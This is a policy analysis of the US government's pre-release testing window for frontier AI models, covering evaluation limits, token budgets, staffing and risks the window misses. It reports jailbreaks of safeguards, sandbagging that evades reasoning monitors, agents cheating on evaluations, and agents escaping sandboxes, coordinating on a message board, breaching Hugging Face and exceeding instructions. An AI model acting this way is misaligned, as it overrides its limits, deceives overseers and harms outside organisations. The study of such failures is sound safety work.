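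The White House gave much the same answer as it had a week earlier, saying that it did not approve releases and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. This denial largely fails to address CNBC's main claim, because approving a release differs from approving its first users. The 28 government messages about cleared partners, which came to light through Protect Democracy's lawsuit, support CNBC's claim about first users. But CNBC was probably wrong to suggest that companies had been free to choose until July. The White House had already objected to new users for Mythos Preview in the spring, and officials were clearing partners by late June.

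### Releases since the framework

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was an obvious test of the finished framework because any sensible threshold for a covered frontier model ought to include it. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

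Astra went first to organisations in the Daybreak programme, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So OpenAI planned a shorter partner stage for Astra than the 13 days it had needed for GPT-5.6, although Astra was the more dangerous model. The government may have done its work earlier. OpenAI's decision to limit the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers may also have reassured officials about the rest of the model.

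OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, after deciding that the model might reach the Critical level. Axios attributed that delay to the company's own judgment. A delay for a developer's own tests looks the same from the outside as a delay for government review, so the dates alone can't show how many days officials had with the model, or whether they used the window at all. The same is true of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came out at the beginning of September, and the later Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Measuring any of these windows would require a dated statement of when the government got access.

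At least one model from the summer, Claude Sonnet 5, seems to have skipped the process. Anthropic launched this cheaper model at about the time the controls on Fable were lifted. *Fable 6 the return of the king* notes that Anthropic appears to have released it without approval and that nobody objected, and concludes that Anthropic has to seek agreement only for models that pose plausible new risks.

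These arrangements could change again soon. The administration reached an agreement with six companies on 29 September, and the new Super Intelligence Force has deadlines in December, including one on external auditors.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. He accepts that no single step did so and rests his case on their combined effect. His argument depends on roughly four premises:

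1. The government can take a frontier model off the market when it chooses.
2. Developers agree to its requests because they fear it will use that power.
3. Through those requests, officials decide what a licensing authority would decide: the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it.
4. A system that does all this is a licensing system, whatever officials call it.

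The events of June support the first premise, although Anthropic complied without challenging the government's authority in court. Stamos understood that authority to rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on presidential powers in emergencies, and called the basis "extremely, extremely thin". He also doubted that Anthropic wanted another lawsuit just before selling shares to the public. A weak legal power can still be effective if challenging it would take months that the company can't spare.

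The second premise is the hardest to establish. OpenAI no doubt took note of what had happened to Anthropic, as Conner writes, but that does not prove it complied for that reason. It had backed the draft order in May and was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the ban on Fable. But OpenAI also said that it disliked the process and accepted it as the best path to a broad release, so it presumably thought that refusing would have left it with a worse one.

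The third premise is well supported for the choice of partners and, in Fable's case, for safeguards. It is weaker for the date of public release, where the evidence is one source's reference to a "green light" and an official's denial. Sonnet 5 is only weak evidence against the premise, since ordinary licensing schemes also exempt less risky products.

The fourth premise is partly about terminology, and "licensing" may make the process sound more orderly than it was. Stamos contrasted the ban on Fable with the Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of a Boeing plane, where Boeing knows which rule is at issue and what it must do to fly again. Anthropic, he said, had no written standard to meet. A written framework has existed since August, but outsiders can't read it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the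 benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

The administration replies that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and that companies decide for themselves. This is largely correct as a statement of law. Even Lutnick's remark that Commerce had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" does not quite contradict it, because Fable was then under export controls and needed the department's consent. But the reply leaves out what would happen to a developer that refused. The best evidence for the administration would be a company that declined a request about a highly capable model, released it anyway and faced no consequences.

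The window seems to be mandatory in practice for the few developers whose models are best at hacking. The case for this is strongest for June and July, when officials were improvising. It is less certain for the autumn, because developers may have learned by then to submit models early enough that officials didn't have to ask.

There is still a case that the government was right to act. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it was not "misplaced" to compare frontier AI to digital nuclear weapons. If officials believe that a model can break into critical systems and that its safeguards have failed, it would be foolish for them to wait for Congress to pass a law. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns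 in two weeks.

David Sacks blamed Anthropic, accusing it of recklessness in releasing Fable and saying its chief executive had come to Washington and in effect announced a cyber weapon (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026)). Stamos, who wanted the ban lifted, also thought Anthropic was partly to blame because it had played up Mythos. But when officials restricted OpenAI as well, Sacks warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from Trump's strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

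The emergency argument is reasonable for the first day or two, when officials had an alarming report and little time to check it. It gets weaker with each day after that. Testers could have tried Amazon's technique on other models fairly quickly, and if Anthropic's results are correct, they would have found that Fable added nothing new. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

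## What testers can find out in thirty days

In the invented timeline above, Heron's testers did not finish in their 30 days. Real testers can sometimes show within a day that a frontier model's safeguards fail. Showing that a model cannot do something dangerous takes much longer, and 30 days is probably too short for the strongest models.

### From access to retest

Testers first need secure access to the model. Either the developer keeps the model on its own computers and gives testers a connection, or the government runs a copy in its own facility. A connection is quicker to set up and keeps the weights in one place, but it might let the developer see the tests, which is a problem if they are classified.

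The testers also have to contain the model. UK AISI deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which AI agents, meaning models that use tools and act with little supervision, took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute had tightened the security of its tests by October but still had work to do. A team therefore has good reason to spend the first days of a window on containment, even though those days count towards the thirty.

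Testers mostly use two kinds of tests for hacking. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a successful attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. Other dangers are harder to test for. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control over a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development.

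Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. For a hacking test, engineers build software that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. On long tasks, the software also has to condense the record of earlier steps, or the model loses track of what it has tried. Bad software makes a strong model look weak, so testers have reason to want help from the developer, whose staff usually know best how to get good work out of their own model. The former official who complained of "hand holding" by companies wanted agencies to be more independent, but a team that works alone may get lower scores from the model.

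The testers then run each task several times, because a model can fail at a task and later succeed. When they analyse the results, they need to look beyond the success rate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes UK AISI's methods, warns that success rates do not show how a model solved a task and that evaluation software can have hard-to-find bugs in many places. A bug can make a capable model fail, while cheating can let a model pass a task it could not otherwise do. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Someone has to read the transcripts to catch either problem.

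CAISI also combines results from different tests into one scale. Its method is based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring model's odds are ten to one, a chance of about 91%.

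Finally, the testers report what they found, the developer makes repairs, and the testers try again. A useful report includes the test conditions as well as the scores. US AISI's (2024) report on OpenAI's o1 model covered the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, the statistical uncertainty and the transcript review. Time can easily run out before the retest because it comes last. If testers report a broken safeguard on day 25, five days remain to fix and retest it.

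### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

Through an ordinary interface, testers use the model as a customer would. They can learn whether the product's safeguards hold, and a single successful jailbreak proves they don't. But if the model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn almost nothing about its underlying ability.

Developers often give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards, which solves that problem. Testers can use it to measure roughly what an attacker would gain from a new jailbreak or from stealing the model. But results from this version do not show how well the public product is protected, so a thorough evaluation needs both versions. Under the American framework, the government reportedly asks for models as close as possible to the release version. If developers took that to mean one version with every safeguard on, officials could test the safeguards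 well but would have a poor measure of how dangerous the model is without them.

Some developers also let testers read a model's internal reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This can reveal that a model has recognised a test or is sandbagging, which means failing on purpose. But the reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers told it to, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. The result does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that clean-looking reasoning is no longer good evidence of an honest effort.

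Testers who have the weights can study the model's internal workings directly. They can also train it further, which is the best way to find out what a thief could turn it into. For example, UK AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could sometimes undo it, so a tester who only queried such a model might have called it safe.

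Each step up in access also creates new ways for something to leak. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), based on a series of expert workshops, presents a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access and evaluation. Developers have reason to resist handing over weights, and a government that wanted them for every covered model would need security at least as good as the developer's own.

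### What government tests have found

The best public evidence about American models comes from Britain. Outsiders still see little of what CAISI finds in unreleased American models, and most of the assessments on NIST's recent list of CAISI's work concern Chinese models that were already public.

**Claude Mythos Preview.** UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the tasks, scores and computing limits but not how many days the testing took. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

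Mythos could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. UK AISI interpreted this failure cautiously, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones. The successes are also limited evidence, because the ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and that its performance against well-defended ones remained uncertain. UK AISI did not attribute any change in the model to these tests.

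A month after Mythos failed to finish Cooling Tower in April, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished it in three of ten attempts. The April result was therefore out of date by the middle of May.

**GPT-5.5.** In April, UK AISI tested the abilities and safeguards of this OpenAI model, which became the second to finish The Last Ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on forbidden requests in general. In response, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and according to the company, its outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test that version before OpenAI released it.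 Transformer complained that everyone else had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked. I think that is right, although the fix may well have worked.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, so they had at most a week unless they got access before the launch. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, and the evaluators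 did not report any changes by Moonshot.

All these models attempted The Last Ones, which makes it the easiest basis for comparison.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions, out of 10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 | Shah |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given | CAISI |
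| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | CAISI |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | Up to 7 | CAISI |

**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company went through standard testing with the government, which asked for no changes, according to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. That commentary takes this as a sign that the testers did not understand what they were looking at. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI had already delayed the model to strengthen its protections, so officials had less to ask for. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without seeing the tests. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

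In another case, CAISI's work clearly changed a product. Its testers and Anthropic found that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed the request, or by swapping some characters for others. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. Along with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and the new classifier for Fable 5, that makes three public examples of changes after a government test or demand. All three concerned safeguards, and no developer has publicly said that it reduced a model's underlying abilities because of one of these tests.

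### Why a failed test is weak evidence of inability

One success is enough to prove that a model can break into a test network. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too soon. UK AISI has measured how often failures happen because testers stopped too soon, and found that it is often enough to be a problem for testers with a deadline.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who had capped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos, and might have reassured the government about all of them. About 8% of UK AISI's smaller hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

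In these tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *s*(*B*) is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, and *g* is the gain per doubling, then over the range tested

*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*(*B*₀) + *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀).

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so *g* would be a little over five points. Whether the model crossed a 20% threshold would then depend on how many tokens the testers used.

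The effect on measured time horizons is larger still. Here a model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI put the horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend in horizons over the past year look about 60% steeper. Newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones, so a fixed budget that was adequate last year may now miss a lot of what newer models can do.

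UK AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to pin down true success rates, and that better software around the models may explain some of the gain. More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as when it runs an attack and sees whether the attack succeeds. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. This is a problem for the American window, because hacking is among the areas where the extra budget matters most.

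Testers can also miss a capability if they make only a few attempts. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, a second set of ten tries would produce no successes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who can rerun the model a few hundred times could succeed even if the rate were far lower.

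Negative results are still useful. They are stronger evidence if the success rate has stopped rising as the budget grows, if transcripts show the model making a real effort, and if extra training does not change the outcome. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" along these lines and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. It now tests frontier models at several budgets. If the NSA's classified benchmark uses one fixed budget, a developer's model could score below the threshold even though it would cross it with a larger budget.

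Testers arguably need to rule out only the abilities that a realistic attacker could afford to use, so they can set aside very expensive attacks. But at UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which many criminals can afford.

### Staff, budgets and queues

The computing for a hacking test is fairly cheap by government standards. At UK AISI's average price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. More expensive models and longer cyber ranges would raise the cost, but staff are probably scarcer than computing. They have to build the tasks, keep the test environment secure and read transcripts that run to millions of words.

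UK AISI began in November 2023, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, it had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025, which is about 15 a year.

CAISI is in a weaker position, as its run of departing directors suggests. It has been renamed CAISSI, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But the order's benchmark is classified, so the centre's formal role in the window is unclear.

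The best cost estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu. It describes CAISI's budget as very limited and doubts that the centre could produce enough evaluations at the speed the order requires. Liu proposes giving the work to research centres sponsored by the Defense Department, and estimates that this would take:

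- 20 to 30 full-time staff to carry out about 15 to 30 evaluations a year;
- 12 to 18 to build secure testing facilities;
- 6 to 10 to write and deliver reports.

The cost would be $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterward. If the low budget covers 15 evaluations and the high one covers 30, each evaluation would cost about $1.5 million after the first year. Liu calls the staffing figures "very general and hypothetical".

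Even with enough teams for the average workload, the evaluator can still have a queue, because developers do not submit models at even intervals. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 models arrive each year and each test takes one team 30 days on average. The workload, *a*, is 30 × 30/365, or about 2.5 teams working continuously, so two teams would fall further behind every month.

Suppose further that models arrive at random and that test times follow an exponential distribution, which means that many tests are short and a few are very long. If there are *c* teams, the average wait before a test can start is

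*W* = *P* × 30/(*c* − *a*) days,

where *P* is the probability that a new submission finds every team busy. With three teams, *P* is about 0.68 and the average wait is about 38 days. With four teams, *P* falls to 0.31 and the wait to about 6 days. The fourth team would spend much of its time idle, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing, but it removes more than a month of delay.

The exponential assumption is a bit pessimistic for tests with a time limit. If every test took exactly 30 days, waits would be roughly half as long. But developers often release models in quick response to one another, which makes queues longer. Shorter tests would reduce waits a lot. With three teams, tests averaging 20 days and the other assumptions unchanged, the wait would be only about four days. An understaffed evaluator will therefore be tempted to shorten its tests, and the previous subsection explains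 what it would miss.

The federation's figures closely match this illustration. Thirty testers for 30 evaluations a year is one person-year per model. Finishing that work in 30 days takes a team of about 12, so 30 testers make up only about two and a half teams. That only just covers the average workload, so the queue would keep growing. Four teams would need nearly 50 testers, not counting the staff needed to build the facilities and write the reports.

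Even with a deadline, a model may have to wait for a free testing team. That wait shortens the test if the 30 days start when officials first receive the model, and delays the developer if they start when a team is ready. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, and Khan makes the similar point that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

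### What short tests can still catch

The case for a short window is stronger than the last two subsections might suggest. Testers can notice that a model is far more dangerous than the last one without measuring the limit of its abilities. UK AISI's results for Mythos showed a large jump even though they understated the model's abilities, since its performance was still improving when the tokens ran out. The assessment of Kimi K3 was rushed and relied heavily on one benchmark, but it still established that the model was well behind the American leaders and ahead of other open-weight models, which is much of what an official would need to know that week.

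Tests of safeguards suit a short window even better, because one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can be beaten. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours. A developer that learns of such a flaw in the first week has time to fix it and let the testers try to break the fix. This suggests running the safeguard tests first, although a developer may still be working on its safeguards when the window opens.

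A quick test risks becoming a stamp of approval. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security told SecureWorld that reviews should not become "a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise", and the same article argued that CAISI's credibility would depend on whether its assessments changed what companies release. That is a good standard but hard for outsiders to apply, because a developer that expects a test may fix the obvious faults beforehand. The test has then done some good even if there is little to report.

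A short test is quite good at finding bad safeguards and large jumps in ability, but poor at certifying that a model is safe. Officials should be most careful when a model does slightly worse than expected. What they test for also matters, since some of the worst dangers arise before a model enters the testing window or after it leaves.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The federation's memo is mainly about who does the testing. Liu objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA might mistakenly designate a model that is not especially dangerous, which would delay the developer without improving security, or it might miss one that is.

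The memo also argues that secrecy gives developers less reason to take part, because they can't see the tests or check that officials apply them equally to every company. This argument is weaker because the window is less voluntary in practice than the order claims. The leading developers have other reasons to cooperate, though smaller ones might be put off.

Liu would separate testing a model from deciding on its release. Federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would run the tests. They already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and they take no money from AI developers. Agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer would give the model directly to one of the centres, which would test it in isolation, keep complete logs and send a classified report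 to the government. The NSA director would then make the decision, with that report on the record.

The report would give one of three answers for each standard: the model exceeds the threshold, it does not, or the result is undetermined. The third option may be the most valuable part of the plan. It lets testers report honestly that a model failed while its scores were still rising. If they could only answer yes or no, they would be more likely to give false reassurance. But the memo doesn't cover what should happen to a model whose result is still undetermined after the 30 days.

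These centres would have no reason to please OpenAI or Google, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be an improvement on one agency checking its own standard, which seems right. Adding another organisation also takes time, and the proposal would fit its work into the same 30 days. Liu thinks the extra credibility is worth the delay.

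In the memo's other main proposal, Federation of American Scientists staff want NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after public comment, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million. Candidates would have to show a specific use in protecting critical infrastructure, adequate security, a public benefit in proportion to their commercial gain, and a willingness to log how they use the model. Being a developer's customer would not count as a qualification. Without such rules, the staff warn, access could go to well-connected companies.

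Changing the tester would not by itself fix the elicitation problem, since a research centre with a small token budget would underestimate a model just as the NSA would. UK AISI advises testers to report the tokens, attempts and time limits behind every score, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. This would be easier than changing the tester and could be done at once. Officials could include these details in a classified report without telling the public anything about the tasks.

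## Risks that a test before release does not reach

Even an excellent 30-day test covers only the period shortly before outside users get a model. The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were still training or testing their models. Models also change after release, the order's threshold measures only hacking ability, and some powerful models never enter the window.

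### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models could reach an internal store of software packages that had internet access.

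Agents had been exploiting this store since training runs in May. They used it as a message board, leaving notes for one another, and made it send internet requests for them. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the problem in July did not know its full extent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI rebuilt the store after agents crashed it on 4 July, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way to reach the internet.

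Two days later an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. Agents then used previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's own monitoring detected the problem on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

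The Medicare case happened first but became public later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered a statistics portal run by the Australian government on 18 June and that, according to the government, it opened both public and non-public files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that this happened during an internal evaluation and that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the model wrote files to a server. OpenAI did not mention this in its account, and investigators had not confirmed it as of late September.

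*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The public rules of the benchmark it was working on told entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents gathering information from US government websites over the summer also went beyond their instructions. Some used developer keys they had found to get data from the Education Department, though they collected only public information.

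On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) noted that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, but Condon's report puts the decision to halt at about 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted less than a week. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without internet access.

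| Incident | Had the developer released the model? | Could a window tied to release have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub upload | No, internal use only | No |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Probably not; EconoTimes calls it a research model | Probably not |
| Hugging Face, July | Main model: no, and OpenAI never intended to. GPT-5.6 Sol: yes | Main model: no. Sol: very little |
| US government websites, summer | Unclear | Unclear |
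| Training run, 20 September | No, still in training | No |

In its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI called the main model a "pre-release model", which suggested that a government test would have reached it eventually. The August account instead describes a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The order's 30-day window comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it does not apply to a model with no planned release.

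Government testing of GPT-5.6 Sol ended in early July. Within days, Sol agents inside OpenAI had reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. A longer test of the product might not have predicted this. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. The lower rate benefits customers, but testers who examine only near-release versions would see very little of what the same model does in the laboratory.

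The window leaves developers to manage the serious danger of accidents inside their own companies. Its defenders can fairly reply that its purpose is to limit what outsiders do with a model, so blaming it for these accidents is a bit unfair. The order also lets developers approach officials while a model is still under development, so a cautious company could use the window earlier. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI announced serious containment failures of their own within a few weeks that summer.

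A longer window could make this danger slightly worse, because a finished model would stay inside the company longer before release. The framework's reported limits on employees' access might offset that if they apply to the developer's staff.

### Change after release

A released model can become more dangerous even if nobody retrains it. The best evidence is UK AISI's tests of token budgets, in which the same models could usually complete hacking tasks about seven times as long when given 20 times as many tokens.

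New information can also improve a model's results. The GitHub upload contained a new method for training a small language model in fewer steps. When the company Prime Intellect later tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, Opus found the upload, used its discoveries and credited it. A test of Opus 4.7 before its release could not have included a method that nobody had published yet.

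Large groups of agents are harder to assess, and the Hugging Face breach suggests that they can do much more than one agent working alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox and that 500 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

If 500 agents each have a 0.5% chance of getting out and can't communicate, two or three would be expected to succeed. If they share a message board, one that gets out could tell the others how, and all 500 could follow. A tester who measured a single agent would correctly report a risk of 0.5% but mislead officials about the risk from the whole group.

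Developers also update their models often. OpenAI wrote in an explanation of its safety policy that advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that required new tests only after a major training run would not cover those improvements. They can be large, as UK AISI found when it tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview after only a month.

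Testers can allow for later improvements by giving a model more computing time and better tools than customers have today, and treating the result as a forecast. This works fairly well for computing, because testers can pay for more of it, but less well for tools that nobody has built yet. A developer that keeps the weights private can also add safeguards or withdraw the model after release, so a missed capability isn't necessarily a permanent mistake.

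### What a hacking threshold leaves out

Because the order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model could be dangerous in some other way and never qualify.

Biology is the obvious example, because a model can approach the top level for biological risk in OpenAI's safety policy before any model reaches the top level for hacking. OpenAI tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top level for biological risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. No OpenAI model reached the top level for hacking until GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The NSA's threshold is secret and may be much lower than OpenAI's, so the June models could have met it anyway.

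A cyber threshold will probably select most of the general-purpose models that officials would want to test for biological risks, because a model that is very good at hacking is usually good at other technical work too. Once officials have a model, they can test it for other dangers.

That argument fails for specialised models. LawAI gives the example of genome language models, which work on genetic sequences. Someone could use such a model to design new pathogens even if it were very bad at hacking. Biden's order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump's has no equivalent. Germany, which decided in June to set up its own AI security institute, also has to choose which risks to cover. LawAI reports that the founding decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and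 nuclear risks, as well as loss of control.

Loss of control overlaps more with hacking, since the agents that reached Hugging Face needed considerable hacking skill. But skill does not explain why some agents took part and others refused, so a hacking score would not have separated them. OpenAI found agents that read the message board, judged the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another agent paused over doubts about running unauthorised code, then went ahead when a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Testers would have to watch how models behave under pressure, but models may behave differently when they detect a test.

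### Models outside the window

Exempt open-weight models and most foreign models do not go through the pre-release window, and they are catching up. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web notes that open models have also broken out of sandboxes.

British and American officials jointly assessed Kimi K3 and published a useful estimate of its abilities, but they had no means of making Moonshot improve its safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, government testers can't keep the model from anyone, though they get better access than any closed developer is likely to offer and can warn defenders about what they find.

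There is a decent case for accepting this gap, because open models also help defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that Hugging Face analysed the July attack on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems.

### Testing before internal use

Testing a model before the company's own staff and systems use it would, in theory, cover most of the incidents above. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already does this in part. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". But Astra was the first model to receive that rating for hacking, so the rule does not seem to have applied to the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

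Deciding when to run such a test is also difficult. The agents did their worst damage during ExploitGym, a safety test that OpenAI ran to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed. They had first learned to misuse the package store during training, before there was a finished model to submit. So the most useful early check should probably examine the sandbox and the monitoring more than the model, and it has to happen before the model is given tools in training.

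OpenAI has moved towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

The September incident is a fair test of safety cases, with mixed results. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong. The safety case did not keep the agent contained, but it probably made the decision to stop easier, because everyone could see which part of the argument had failed.

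Monitoring looks more promising, though OpenAI's figures may overstate how well it works. The company calculated that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, and Astra's written reasoning reveals less than earlier models' did.

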